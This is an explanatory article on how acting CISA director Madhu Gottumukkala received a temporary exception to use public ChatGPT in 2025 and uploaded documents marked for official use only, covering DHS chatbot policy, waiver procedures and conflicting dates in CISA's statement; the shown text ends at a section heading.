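# The exception that let acting CISA director Madhu Gottumukkala use ChatGPT in 2025

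## Who was Madhu Gottumukkala, and why was ChatGPT blocked at Homeland Security?

In 2025 Madhu Gottumukkala, acting director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), asked for and received permission to use the public version of OpenAI's ChatGPT. CISA's parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), then blocked the chatbot for most of its employees. Gottumukkala uploaded contracting documents to ChatGPT that summer, and Politico disclosed both the permission and the uploads on January 27, 2026. The documents were not classified, but some were marked "for official use only" (FOUO), according to unnamed officials cited in a Daily Caller News Foundation summary. Agencies put that marking on sensitive, unclassified information that is not for public release. CISA replied that Gottumukkala had used ChatGPT under a temporary exception that it also gave some other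 employees. It called the use "short-term and limited" in a statement quoted in Mediaite's *Trump’s Cyber Chief Uploaded Sensitive Files To ChatGPT*.

### The agency and its acting director

CISA helps protect the networks of federal civilian agencies and the country's physical and digital critical infrastructure. It is part of DHS, whose other agencies, called components, include the Coast Guard and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. The DHS chief information officer sets technology policy for the whole department, and the components' own technology offices carry it out. Gottumukkala's request went to CISA's technology office, the Office of the Chief Information Officer (OCIO).

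Gottumukkala came to Washington from South Dakota's state government. Kristi Noem, then the governor, made him the state's chief technology officer in August 2024 and its chief information officer a month later, which put him in charge of the state's technology bureau. After becoming secretary of homeland security, Noem picked him for deputy director of CISA. CISA said in its announcement that he had worked in information technology for more than 24 years, including jobs in telecoms and health technology, and had a doctorate in information systems from Dakota State University.

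Accounts of his qualifications for the post differ. CISA said he had overseen technology and cybersecurity initiatives across South Dakota. When Noem chose him, Cybersecurity Dive reported that he had a background in software engineering but none in cybersecurity or homeland security. Both descriptions may be fair, since a state's chief information officer can be responsible for security without having worked in the field. He was also one of the few political appointees at an agency facing heavy layoffs. Cybersecurity Dive later called him a reliable political ally of the Trump administration and noted his close ties to Noem.

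Gottumukkala's start date matters because DHS changed its rules on ChatGPT in the same weeks. He was to start at CISA on May 16, according to HSToday's *Madhu Gottumukkala Named New Deputy Director of CISA*, and MeriTalk's *CISA Taps Gottumukkala as Deputy Director* says he would stay in his South Dakota job until that day. CISA's formal announcement followed on Monday, May 19. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA’s executive director is leaving the agency* (2025) says he joined in late April, but that is more likely when his selection became public.

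Bridget Bean was still running the agency, and the announcement quotes her as the official performing the director's duties. Gottumukkala told staff that month that he would become acting director on May 30, and CISA listed him in that role in June, when Bean's retirement became public. He held it until late February 2026, when DHS moved him to a job at its headquarters, as Axios reported in *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026).

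### How DHS first allowed ChatGPT

For a year and a half before Gottumukkala arrived, DHS had encouraged its staff to use ChatGPT. On October 24, 2023, Eric Hysen, then the department's chief information officer and its first chief AI officer, signed a policy statement on commercial generative AI tools, meaning those the general public can use or buy. Hysen wrote that DHS "must enable and encourage" responsible use of them, according to FedScoop's *DHS releases commercial generative AI guidance*. The push came partly from Alejandro Mayorkas, then the secretary. Hysen told FedScoop that Mayorkas had tried ChatGPT in his private life soon after its release and had asked how the department could benefit.

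DHS would keep a list of conditionally approved tools, and the early ones were ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing Chat, Anthropic's Claude 2 and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2. Staff could use them on "open-source information only", which in government usage means information that is already public. MeriTalk reported that staff also needed a supervisor's approval, a course on the responsible use of AI, and the department's annual courses on cybersecurity and on protecting personal information. Hysen's examples of suitable work included writing first drafts that a person would then review, researching public material and preparing for meetings.

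In practice, an employee went to a manager and then to a training session, which DHS was holding weekly. Hysen described this procedure in FedScoop's *Homeland Security employees expressing ‘good interest’ in using public generative AI tools* and said the department was not specifically tracking how much employees used each tool. Compliance with the rule about public information therefore depended heavily on what staff had learned in training and on their own judgment about what to paste into a chat window.

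The department published a privacy impact assessment alongside the policy, dated November 19, 2023. Federal agencies write these assessments to explain how a system could expose personal information and how they will address that risk. DHS (2023) defined the tools as ones "not procured for use for specific Department missions". Staff would therefore be using the same products as everyone else, rather than systems the department had bought and configured for a particular job.

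According to the assessment, DHS put each tool through a four-step review before adding it to the list, covering its likely uses, its security, its terms of service, and any legal, privacy or civil rights problems. Officials then listed more than a dozen privacy risks with a remedy for each. They considered the risk that staff would mishandle personal information in a chatbot's output only partially mitigated by training and rules of behavior. They considered the risk of inadequate training mitigated because everyone had to take the annual course before using any approved tool. Neither the training nor the rules would physically stop an employee from entering the wrong document.

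Early in 2025 the department's inspector general criticized it for lacking sufficient mechanisms to oversee its framework for evaluating commercial tools, according to Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*. The criticism concerned oversight in general and is not evidence of a leak.

Some other departments had been stricter. The Department of Energy blocked ChatGPT but made exceptions for particular business and mission needs, and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not make it available on its network, as FedScoop reported in *More federal agencies join in temporarily blocking or banning ChatGPT*. In its 2026 statement, CISA described a policy much like Energy's, with ChatGPT blocked by default and exceptions available on request.

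### DHSChat

DHS meanwhile built its own chatbot, DHSChat, and launched it on December 17, 2024 for the roughly 19,000 employees at its headquarters and selected pilot users in ten of its operating agencies. Boyce (2024) announced it in *DHS’s Responsible Use of Generative AI Tools* on behalf of the AI Corps, a team of specialists the department had recruited that year. Boyce explained that DHSChat used the same AI technology as the commercial products but ran inside a secure environment, so staff could use it with nonpublic data. They could still use ChatGPT and Claude only with public information.

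DHSChat had limits too. At its launch, the department meant to keep it away from Social Security numbers, medical records and personal information about refugees and asylum seekers, according to Axios' *Mayorkas unveils new chatbot for Homeland Security staff* (2024). Classified information and certain especially sensitive categories of information about critical infrastructure were also barred.

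By mid-2025, the U.S. Coast Guard's *Guide to USCG-Authorized Generative AI Tools* allowed FOUO material in DHSChat, along with personally identifiable information, law enforcement sensitive material, sensitive security information and ordinary controlled unclassified information, the government's broader category for sensitive but unclassified data. It is hard to tell whether DHS had relaxed its rules on personal data since December or the Coast Guard was summarizing them loosely, and the guide refers users to each tool's own rules for further exclusions. But the guide clearly permits FOUO material, so an employee who wanted a chatbot to summarize an FOUO document had, in principle, an approved tool for it.

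### The May 2025 memo, and two accounts of its purpose

In May 2025 Antoine McCord, by then the department's chief information officer, ended Hysen's arrangement with a memo that revoked the conditional approvals for commercial generative AI tools and withdrew the older guidance. In it, he also told the components' technology offices to restrict access. He gave administrative reasons: the existing guidance was out of date, and staff should use the department's internally developed tools.

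Reuters gave a different reason on May 23, 2025. Two people familiar with the matter told the news agency that DHS officials had abruptly shut off access to all commercial AI tools that month because they suspected workers of using them improperly with sensitive data. Staff could still use the internal tool. The story, *Exclusive-Musk’s DOGE expanding his Grok AI in U.S. government, raising conflict concerns*, investigated how the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, used Grok, the chatbot from his company xAI. InnovationAus republished it as *Musk’s DOGE expand Grok AI in US govt, raising concerns*.

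Neither source gave a name, and the article does not identify the workers, the data or the component involved. The two sources also told Reuters that DOGE staff had pressed DHS officials to use Grok, which the department had not approved. A DHS spokesperson denied that. The department did not respond to Reuters' questions about the shutdown and the suspicions behind it.

The two explanations could both be true. A chief information officer who had learned of careless use might well write a memo that cited outdated guidance and better internal tools but left out the suspicions. The department did have an internal alternative, which was five months old by then. But it could have updated its guidance without cutting off access, and the speed of the shutdown, if Reuters' sources described it correctly, fits a reaction to some event better than a routine policy change. The inspector general's complaint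 about weak oversight makes misuse more plausible but doesn't prove it. The memo gives the official reasons, and the suspected misuse is so far a credible report from two unnamed people.

If that report is right, DHS blocked public ChatGPT because it feared that employees were putting sensitive material into it, and only weeks later the acting head of CISA put in documents marked FOUO.

### How the ban reached staff

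On June 25, 2025, the Coast Guard's internal news service ran a notice by Murray (2025), *Coast Guard updates policy on using Generative AI tools*. Murray wrote that, because of new DHS policy, members had to immediately stop using commercial tools like ChatGPT for work and cancel any subscriptions.

Murray offered three government tools in place of the commercial products: DHSChat, the Army's CamoGPT and the Air Force's NIPRGPT. She said that all three, unlike the commercial tools, provided a secure environment for FOUO and other sensitive information. She did not bring up suspected misuse. Most of the notice is friendly encouragement, including mention of DHSChat training sessions that week and advice to check the output for invented facts.

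Reuters had described the shutdown as complete by May 23, but a month later the Coast Guard was still telling people to stop "immediately." McCord's order evidently took time to reach the components. DHSChat, the main DHS replacement, had only just become available to everyone in the Coast Guard, weeks after the department withdrew approval for the commercial products. Conditions at CISA may have been different in those weeks.

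DHS has since revised its general directive on AI. The new version took effect in September 2026 and mostly follows the 2025 version, according to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026). It now lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement in the directive, including its outright prohibitions, if the waiver is consistent with law and government-wide policy. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that waivers have no expiry date and need no independent review or notice to Congress or the public. The provision came more than a year after Gottumukkala's exception, so it could not have been the basis for it.

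### Where the text goes

All these products look much alike to an employee, who types a question or attaches a file and gets an answer from a language model. They differ in who holds the text afterwards and on what terms, which is why a department can ban one and promote another that runs on the same technology.

Text that a user enters in public ChatGPT goes to OpenAI, which may use it to improve answers for other people, according to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*. What OpenAI may do with a particular file depends on the account's terms and settings. The usual worry is that part of the file might appear in a stranger's conversation, and TechRepublic noted that ChatGPT had more than 800 million active users. The simpler problem is that a document meant to stay within government has left its systems, and a private company now holds a copy.

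DHSChat avoids this because the department set it up so that what employees enter does not leave federal networks. An employee can still misuse it, for instance by entering data that the rules exclude, but that data stays inside the government.

Government-authorized versions of ChatGPT fall between these two. The text goes to a service that OpenAI runs, but the agency has a contract and its own controls. The Treasury Department's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Impact Assessment for the Treasury ChatGPT Enterprise* (2026) describes one such arrangement, which uses the edition of ChatGPT that OpenAI sells to organizations. Treasury's system deletes uploaded files after 48 hours, and prompts and chats after 30 days. What employees enter remains in the department's custody and control, and OpenAI does not train its models on it. The department's security operations center receives a copy of every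 prompt and conversation, with the names of any uploaded files.

With those controls in place, Treasury lets staff use ChatGPT Enterprise on all but its most sensitive data. It still lists the upload of restricted or even classified material as a privacy risk. The safeguards limit how long a misplaced document stays in the system and make it easier for the department to notice, but they do not prevent the upload.

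The Department of Health and Human Services allowed more. It offered ChatGPT to all its employees and told them by email that they could enter "most internal data, including procurement sensitive data", as 404 Media reported in *HHS Asks All Employees to Start Using ChatGPT*. They still could not enter classified information, Social Security numbers or trade secrets. Procurement data is similar to the contracting files in Gottumukkala's case, so whether an official may put such a file into ChatGPT depends largely on whose version of ChatGPT the official is using.

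Authorized versions have spread quickly since then. On April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that ChatGPT Enterprise had received Moderate authorization from FedRAMP, the program that vets cloud services for the US government's security requirements. FedRAMP had listed the product first for priority treatment, and gave as one reason that it "guarantees data separation and protection". The government edition lacks some features of the commercial one, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, and software that calls the models directly has to use a separate government address. By August OpenAI was offering its GPT-5.6 models to agencies this way, according to *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026).

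The Pentagon followed on August 31 with ChatGPT Mil, after what Tucker (2026) described in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* as months of security testing. It runs on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI site, which also offers Google's Gemini and a government edition of Grok. ChatGPT Mil is for unclassified work such as planning, logistics and administration, and the department says it can serve more than three million people, as Lopez reported in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*.

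None of this is a reason to excuse or condemn what happened in 2025, because the FedRAMP authorization came about nine months after Gottumukkala's uploads and he used the public version of ChatGPT.

### The memo and the arrival

McCord's memo and Gottumukkala's first day at CISA both fell in May, probably within about two weeks of each other. Reuters' sources said the shutdown happened that month, and Reuters published its story on May 23. If the memo and the shutdown were parts of one decision, as their content suggests, DHS acted between May 1 and May 23. Gottumukkala started on May 16, so DHS revoked the approvals either before he arrived or within about a week afterward.

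Either way, he had little or no time under the 2023 policy, which would have limited him to public information anyway. The department had withdrawn its general permission to use ChatGPT by May 30, when he was due to take over as acting director, and anyone at CISA who still wanted the public version needed an exception.

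## How did Gottumukkala get permission to use ChatGPT?

Gottumukkala himself asked for an exception soon after he arrived at CISA in May 2025, according to TechRepublic's summary of what three unnamed officials told Politico. Mediaite, also citing Politico, reported that he made the request to the agency's technology office, the OCIO. CISA and its anonymous critics agree that he received permission. Marci McCarthy, CISA's director of public affairs, confirmed this in an emailed statement to MeriTalk reporter Hansen.

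Only the permission is on the record. The account of the request comes from anonymous sources, and nobody has published the request or its date. Gottumukkala may have asked in his first two weeks, as deputy director, or after May 30, as acting director. In either post he outranked the people who received the request.

Of the four officials who spoke to Politico, only one is quoted as saying that Gottumukkala "forced CISA's hand into making them give him ChatGPT ...". In the remarks quoted by TechRepublic and Mediaite, the official did not say whether Gottumukkala gave an order, kept asking after a refusal, or simply asked from a position that made refusal awkward.

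The official may also have had reasons to dislike Gottumukkala. The government put at least six career employees on leave that summer after he took a disputed polygraph test, according to TechRepublic, and he later tried to remove CISA's chief information officer. But the same events would give an honest witness good reason to stay anonymous, so they are weak evidence about whether the official was telling the truth.

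McCarthy called the permission an authorized exception, but in the parts of her statement that the outlets quote, she did not say how Gottumukkala got it. She and the official could both be right, because an office can give in to pressure and still complete the paperwork correctly.

### Was he the only person with an exception?

Gottumukkala was not the only employee with an exception. McCarthy said that "some employees" had the temporary exception, and both TechRepublic and Hansen wrote that the prohibition applied to most staff. Some accounts give the impression that DHS made an exception only for him. SC Media's *CISA acting director reportedly uploaded sensitive documents to ChatGPT* says he received an exception "while other employees were prohibited", and Mediaite wrote that DHS had blocked ChatGPT for all its employees when he joined.

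"All" and "most" may refer to different times. Reuters' sources had described a shutdown of every commercial AI tool in May, and exceptions granted later would have made the block partial.

McCarthy did not say how many people had exceptions, who they were, or when they got them. The timing matters because the official claimed that Gottumukkala forced the exception. If colleagues already had access when he asked, he used a route that was open to others. If CISA created the exception for him and later extended it to others, their access does little to rebut the official's claim.

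His reason for wanting ChatGPT is also unclear. According to Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Chief's ChatGPT Use Reveals 'Shadow AI' Risks* (2026), CISA said he used it for work but did not specify the task. In Gulf News's *Indian-origin US cyber agency chief uploaded sensitive files to ChatGPT*, Lacsina wrote that the OCIO granted the exception "as part of an initiative to explore AI tools", but gave no source, and the other accounts do not mention such an initiative. The idea may have come from McCarthy's remarks about CISA's commitment to AI and President Trump's executive order encouraging its use.

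Justifying the exception would have required explaining why DHSChat was not adequate. Gottumukkala may not yet have been able to use it at CISA, since it was still reaching parts of the department as late as June 2025. Or he may have preferred a product he already knew.

### How DHS waivers and exceptions work

When an agency properly departs from a security rule, a responsible official accepts a known risk for a stated reason, usually for a limited time. DHS (2011) set out its procedure for doing this in version 8.0 of Sensitive Systems Policy Directive 4300A, its security policy for systems that hold sensitive but unclassified information.

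The policy allowed two kinds of departure from its requirements. A waiver was for a component that temporarily could not comply. It lasted up to six months, or longer if the department's chief information security officer (CISO) approved that in exceptional circumstances. An exception was for a component that could never fully comply, for example because it relied on a commercial product that nobody could configure to meet the requirement. However, one introductory sentence in the policy applies the six-month limit to both.

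In those terms, CISA's "temporary exception" was a waiver. McCarthy may just have been using ordinary English, or the department may have changed its vocabulary since 2011. The permission may also never have gone through this kind of procedure, and someone in the OCIO may simply have added a few names to the list of users the web filter let through.

Under the 2011 policy, a request went through several people:

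1. The owner of the affected system submitted it, often using a draft by a security officer, and consulted the authorizing official, who accepts the risk of running that system.
2. The component's own CISO, or its information systems security manager, approved the request and sent it to headquarters.
3. The DHS CISO decided.

Financial systems also needed approval from finance chiefs, and systems with significant personal information needed it from the component's privacy officer.

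The component had to explain how the rule interfered with its mission and what it would do to reduce the risk. For a waiver, it also needed a plan with milestones for returning to compliance. For an exception, it had to describe its compensating controls, meaning other safeguards that make up for the missing one. For example, an agency that let someone reach a blocked website might record everything that person uploaded, or allow access only from a computer with no sensitive files.

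A component could renew a waiver by repeating the same steps. Once the waiver's total time passed twelve months, the head of the component had to approve the request before it went to the DHS CISO, and the component had to report a material weakness, an auditing term for a serious failure of controls. Components also had to list every approved waiver in their reports under the federal information security law.

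CBP's *Waivers and Exceptions Request Form* (2009), which Customs and Border Protection revised in December 2010, gives a good idea of the paperwork. The customs agency copied the form from DHS with only small changes. Its CISO appears as the requester and had to:

- choose a waiver, a second waiver or an exception;
- cite the rule by section number and copy out its text;
- describe the rule's effect on operations, the steps to reduce the risk, and management's acceptance of whatever risk remained;
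- for a waiver, explain how the agency would comply within six months and whether it had the resources to do so.

Staff at headquarters gave each request a tracking number. The DHS CISO then signed and dated the form, marked it approved or disapproved, and gave a reason for any refusal. CBP told applicants to mark unclassified requests "For Official Use Only" because they describe weaknesses in government systems. A signed approval for Gottumukkala could therefore exist even if the public has never seen it.

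The procedure was poorly suited to letting one person use one website. Each request had to name a system and give its inventory number, and DHS counted a system as its own only if the department owned, leased or operated it, or if a contractor or another government agency operated it on the department's behalf. Public ChatGPT met none of these conditions. CISA could instead have named its own network as the system whose restrictions it wanted to loosen, but nothing published indicates that it did.

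The policy was also 14 years old when Gottumukkala made his request, and the version in force in 2025 may have differed in important ways. DHS had issued a companion handbook in November 2015 and later told its inspector general that it was significantly updating that too, HSToday reported. DHS OIG's *Evaluation of DHS’ Information Security Program for Fiscal Year 2021* (2022) listed six deficiencies, including outdated security guidance that contradicted other department policies. It also described the DHS CISO as the official with primary responsibility for protecting the department's information, which suggests that the top of the approval chain had not changed by then.

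Waivers were probably still in use in 2025. That September, Biometric Update's *CBP fails to protect data on tens of thousands of mobile devices* described an audit that found 38 distinct weaknesses in four of the customs agency's mobile apps. The agency had not addressed them through action plans or waivers, and that criticism would make little sense if waivers were no longer in use.

No source shows which procedure CISA used for Gottumukkala, or whether it used a written one. The 2011 policy is useful as a list of what a careful approval would include.

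### What is known about the terms

Most of those elements are missing from the public record of the 2025 exception. Senator Charles Grassley (2026) wrote to Gottumukkala that February to ask CISA for the reason for the exception, the approval records and any guidance on its scope.

| Element | What is known | From whom | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requester | Gottumukkala asked personally | Three unnamed officials, via TechRepublic | The request itself, and whether anyone submitted it formally for him |
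| Reason | He used ChatGPT for work | CISA, via Bloomberg Law | The need he stated, and why DHSChat would not meet it |
| Approver | The request went to CISA's OCIO | Politico, via Mediaite | Who approved it, and whether DHS headquarters agreed |
| Permitted data | Nothing specific; CISA called the use "limited" | McCarthy, via Hansen | Any rule about what he could enter or upload |
| Controls | "DHS controls" were in place | McCarthy, via Hansen | What they were, and whether any applied only to exempted users |
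| Start | Some time after he reached CISA in May 2025 | Three unnamed officials, via TechRepublic | The date |
| End | The exception was temporary, and he last used ChatGPT in mid-July 2025 | McCarthy, via Mediaite | The expiry date, if it had one |
| Other holders | "Some employees" | McCarthy, via Mediaite | How many, who they were, and whether they had the same terms |

The most important missing fact is who approved the exception. McCarthy confirmed that Gottumukkala had permission but, in the passages the outlets quote, did not name the person or office that gave it. Lacsina credited the OCIO, a reasonable guess because the request went there. Under a procedure like the one in the 2011 policy, though, the component's office would only have forwarded the request to headquarters for a decision.

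The "DHS controls" could have been safeguards designed for the exception, such as a limit on file uploads, or they could equally have been the monitoring that already covered everyone on the network. TechRepublic described sensors that detected the uploads and issued automated warnings, and those sensors might well have been running anyway. Only safeguards designed for the exception would count as compensating controls in the usual sense, because they would replace some of the protection that CISA gave up when it unblocked the site.

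The exception's end date may not be the date of last use, since an employee can stop using a tool weeks before the permission runs out. If Gottumukkala got access on May 16 and stopped in mid-July, as CISA said, he used ChatGPT for about two months at most. Some of the unnamed officials place uploads in early August, which would make it nearly three. Both periods fit within the six months that DHS allowed for a waiver in 2011, so the length of the exception is no cause for concern, though even a short exception can be risky if nobody has limited what the user may upload.

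### The OCIO and its boss

The OCIO had to decide, or at least process, a request from someone who was in charge of it or soon would be. Its head was Robert Costello, whom Gottumukkala later tried to remove. When an ordinary employee asks for access to a blocked website, a manager can judge whether the work requires it, and the OCIO can refuse without much fear of the consequences. Once Gottumukkala was acting director, nobody at CISA outranked him, and Costello's staff would have been refusing the head of their agency.

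That makes the OCIO's approval weaker evidence that the request had merit, since the office had a reason to agree whether or not it thought so. It doesn't prove that Gottumukkala pressed the office. Agency heads need software too, and a chief information officer might sensibly decide that a short trial by their boss was worth the risk.

The 2011 procedure partly addressed this problem by leaving the decision to the DHS CISO, who did not work for the component. The head of a component had a role in ordinary waivers only when they ran past a year, as an additional check on the staff below. The waiver rules had no special provision for a head who wanted a waiver. Even so, the DHS CISO would have had much less to lose by refusing than the head's own staff.

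### Could CISA make an exception to a department-wide memo?

Antoine McCord's May 2025 memo covered the whole department, and a component's technology office normally cannot set aside an order from the department's chief information officer without that officer's permission. But in the memo, McCord told those offices to "restrict" access to commercial AI tools, a word that can leave room for judgment. CISA may have understood this as an instruction to block ChatGPT by default while allowing individual exceptions, which is how McCarthy described the agency's practice in January 2026. McCord may also have told the components, in the memo or separately, that they could grant exceptions.

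McCord could have approved the request himself. *DHS CIO Antoine McCord to exit agency* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that he was also the department's acting CISO, but did not say when he took that job. If he already held it in the spring of 2025, and if DHS still used something like the 2011 procedure, the request would have gone to him for the final decision. Because he had just ordered the restriction, he would have been well placed to judge whether an exception undermined it.

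McCord also moved headquarters staff into important chief information officer posts at the components, which suggests he wanted firm control over their technology offices. These moves do not show how much freedom CISA's office had in 2025.

By then, DHS also had AI Directive 139-08 in force. Randolph Alles, the undersecretary for management, signed it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, according to FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance*. It covered how the department and its components buy, test and operate AI, and it banned certain uses. For example, staff could not use AI for unlawful or improper mass surveillance, or rely on its output as the sole basis for a law enforcement action or for denying someone government benefits.

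Under the directive, the chief AI officer led AI governance and the chief information officer had to ensure that AI use met cybersecurity requirements, according to ExecutiveGov. A request to use public ChatGPT could reasonably have gone to either of them. But the directive's list of banned uses, as FedScoop summarized it, did not include ordinary work with a commercial chatbot, so Gottumukkala needed an exception to McCord's memo more than to the directive. The directive did forbid sharing department data with third parties for uses that would break the law or government policy.

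The best evidence that CISA had the authority to act alone would be a clause in the memo, or a later instruction from McCord, that let component chief information officers approve exceptions. A signed request with a headquarters tracking number would show that the department had approved this one. If DHS still required components to report their waivers, CISA's security report for 2025 should also list the exception. A change to the web filter's settings or an email from Gottumukkala asking for ChatGPT would not be enough to prove that the exception was authorized.

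If the only approval was an internal CISA message, the exception could still have been valid if McCord had left such decisions to the components. If he had not, McCarthy's word "authorized" would be true only in the sense that someone at CISA had approved it.

### The waiver power DHS added in 2026

In September 2026, DHS added a waiver power to Directive 139-08 that gives the chief AI officer a much simpler way to set aside the department's AI rules. There is no evidence that Gottumukkala's case prompted the change.

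"A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule," Tom Bowman told Wilkinson, complaining about the lack of review, notice and expiry dates. The 2011 security policy at least partly addressed each complaint. It required a privacy officer's approval for systems with significant personal information, made components report their waivers, and normally limited each waiver to six months. In the revised AI directive, DHS also narrowed the chief privacy officer's job from ensuring that AI "does not erode" privacy protections to ensuring that it complies with them.

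A waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so the chief AI officer cannot use one to permit something a statute forbids. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, still considered the loophole enormous. She argued that any competent chief AI officer could put together a justification that explained away a conflict with other policies.

Her objection is strongest where DHS's rules are stricter than the law. The limit should prevent a waiver for any practice that is already illegal, whatever the directive allows, but it offers no protection when only the department's own rule forbids the practice. A block on a commercial chatbot could easily be such a rule.

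The critics mainly worried about surveillance. DHS kept its ban on improper large-scale monitoring in the revised directive, but that same September Immigration and Customs Enforcement awarded a $125 million contract for services that would make it possible to monitor a million people. An agency spokesperson told Wilkinson that the agency would check any use of AI under the contract against the directive. Some of Wilkinson's sources doubted that this check would mean much, because the chief AI officer could waive the relevant rule.

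The new power would have one advantage over letting CISA's own technology office decide a request like Gottumukkala's, because the chief AI officer works for the department and does not report to the head of CISA. But it might not have applied to his case, because the chief AI officer can waive the directive's requirements, and a separate memo from the chief information officer restricted ChatGPT in 2025.

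## What did CISA say in January 2026, and do the dates fit?

CISA's public defense of Gottumukkala consists of a few sentences that Marci McCarthy emailed to reporters in the last week of January 2026. Grassley (2026) cites Politico's January 27 report for the phrase "short-term and limited", so Politico had at least part of the statement by then. Bloomberg Law attributed its account of the exception to a CISA statement dated January 28. McCarthy may have sent every outlet the same email, or she may have added sentences as questions came in.

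The only date she gave, for Gottumukkala's last use of ChatGPT, falls before the August security warnings that unnamed officials described to Politico. She did not mention the FOUO documents in the sentences the outlets quote.

### The statement, claim by claim

McCarthy wrote that Gottumukkala "was granted permission to use ChatGPT with DHS controls in place", but she did not say who approved it or describe the controls. If she meant the sensors that issued the August warnings, her reassurance relied on the same equipment that the officials cited as evidence of a problem. The controls would have kept the FOUO documents inside the government if they blocked uploads, but if they only issued warnings, security staff may have been alerted after the files had already left.

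She then called the use "short-term and limited". Without a start date, nobody outside the government can check whether it was short-term. "Limited" could refer to the number of sessions, the kind of task or the kind of data. Only a limit on data would be relevant to the FOUO documents, because someone can upload sensitive files in even a few sessions. Grassley asked Gottumukkala what the "short-term and limited" scope was and, separately, what the actual scope had been.

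McCarthy called Gottumukkala's use of ChatGPT "short-term" and the exception "temporary". Cyber Security News applied "short-term and limited" to the exception, so its readers could easily conclude that CISA had approved only a brief period of access, which McCarthy did not say.

She next wrote that Gottumukkala "last used ChatGPT in mid-July 2025" under an "authorized temporary exception granted ...". She didn't say when he started. If the date is right, he uploaded nothing in August. He could still have uploaded FOUO documents in June or July, so she was disputing the timing of the uploads here without denying that they happened.

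IBTimes UK's *Cyber Chief Madhu Gottumukkala Caught in ChatGPT Scandal*, which quotes this part of the email most fully, describes it as "disproving" the officials' timeline. That is too strong, because McCarthy gave a different date without a record to support it. TechRepublic wrote more accurately that she disputed parts of Politico's reporting. *CISA Acting Director’s ChatGPT Uploads Again Draw Internal Anonymous Claims* (Pandagle, 2026) also misreads her statement, saying the authorization itself "was for mid-July 2025". McCarthy gave mid-July as the time of his last use, and the permission must have begun earlier if he had used ChatGPT before then.

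McCarthy also said that CISA continued to block ChatGPT by default "unless granted an exception". That block has no bearing on what an exempted employee uploaded. Her statement means that employees could still get exceptions in January 2026, six months after Gottumukkala had, by her account, stopped using his. McCarthy did not say whether anyone held one at the time, or whether CISA had tightened the terms since the summer.

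Her remaining claim, as Hansen quoted it, was that CISA is "unwavering in its commitment to harnessing AI" to modernize government and carry out President Trump's executive order. This may explain why the agency was receptive to a request for a chatbot, but it does not explain the choice of public ChatGPT over DHSChat or address the report about FOUO documents.

McCarthy disputed a date in the ChatGPT story but did not address the documents. That makes it a little more likely that the uploads took place, because she was willing to criticize a story when she thought it was wrong. When reporters asked about Gottumukkala's attempt that same month to remove Costello, she criticized reporting based on "inaccurate or incomplete information" from "disgruntled individuals at CISA", as IBTimes UK quoted her. Still, her silence about the documents is not an admission, since press officers often decline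 to discuss security incidents and a short email cannot cover everything. It is much weaker evidence than the officials' own account.

### The dates side by side

| Date in 2025 | Event | Who gave the date |
|---|---|---|
| May 16 | Gottumukkala is due to start at CISA | HSToday |
| May, soon after he arrived | He asks for permission to use ChatGPT | Three unnamed officials, via TechRepublic |
| Mid-July | He uses ChatGPT for the last time | McCarthy, via IBTimes UK |
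| First week of August | Sensors issue several warnings | One unnamed official, via TechRepublic |
| August | He discusses the incident with Costello and Spencer Fisher, CISA's chief counsel | IBTimes UK |

Nobody disputes the dates in May, but the later dates conflict. CISA says Gottumukkala stopped using ChatGPT in mid-July, yet the warnings came in the first week of August. If "mid-July" means any day from July 11 to July 20, the warnings came 12 to 27 days after the date CISA gives.

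The evidence for August is uneven. TechRepublic wrote that sensors detected the uploads that month, but it attributed the detail about the first week to a single official. Hansen, who pointed out the conflict with CISA's date, wrote that the warnings were "as recent as the first week of August". That wording allows for earlier warnings, perhaps in July. If there were any, only the later warnings would be hard to reconcile with McCarthy's date.

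The difference of two or three weeks matters because McCarthy's claim that the use was authorized extends only to mid-July. If Gottumukkala was still uploading files in August, CISA gave the public a wrong date, and he may have been acting after his permission ran out. If he uploaded everything by mid-July, CISA's date is correct, and the remaining question is whether the exception allowed him to enter FOUO material.

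### Possible explanations for the gap

Gottumukkala could have uploaded the documents by mid-July, and the security system could have flagged them two or three weeks later. Some monitoring software checks a file as it leaves the network, but security staff also search stored records for what the software missed. A single search in early August could have produced several warnings within a few days.

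Gadget Review's *U.S. Acting Cyber Chief Uploaded Sensitive Files to ChatGPT* reports that this is what happened, with uploads in July and warnings in August. The explanation is attractive because it would allow everyone to be right, but that is not evidence for it. McCarthy did not offer it in the sentences quoted from her email. TechRepublic describes the warnings as automated and designed to prevent the loss of government data, which gives some reason to doubt the delay, since a warning two weeks late would do little to prevent a loss. But a scheduled scan of old records is also automated, so the description does not rule out a delay.

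Another possibility is that Gottumukkala kept using ChatGPT after mid-July. McCarthy's sentence most naturally means that he stopped then, but read very literally, it could mean only that his last use *under the exception* was in mid-July. Later use without an exception would have required a way past the default block. For instance, CISA might have been slow to remove him from the list of exempted users after his permission ended.

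Gottumukkala might also have tried and failed to upload something in August. A filter that blocks a file can still issue a warning, and McCarthy could then fairly say that Gottumukkala had not used ChatGPT since July. This explanation fits less well with the officials' account, in which the sensors detected uploads, but a summary of a summary can easily lose the difference between a completed upload and an attempted one.

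Or one side may be wrong. Both McCarthy and the officials were describing events about six months old. McCarthy gave "mid-July" rather than the exact day a log would show. She may have rounded the date on purpose, relied on Gottumukkala's memory, or mistaken the day the exception expired for the day he last used it. Gottumukkala met Costello and Fisher in August, and an official who remembered those meetings could have misdated the warnings to the same month.

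CISA and the official who said Gottumukkala "abused" the permission each had a reason to prefer their own dates. If he stopped using ChatGPT earlier, all of his use falls within the period that McCarthy called authorized, which helps CISA. A later date suits the official's accusation. These motives are roughly equal, so they do not help much in deciding who is right.

### The record that would decide it

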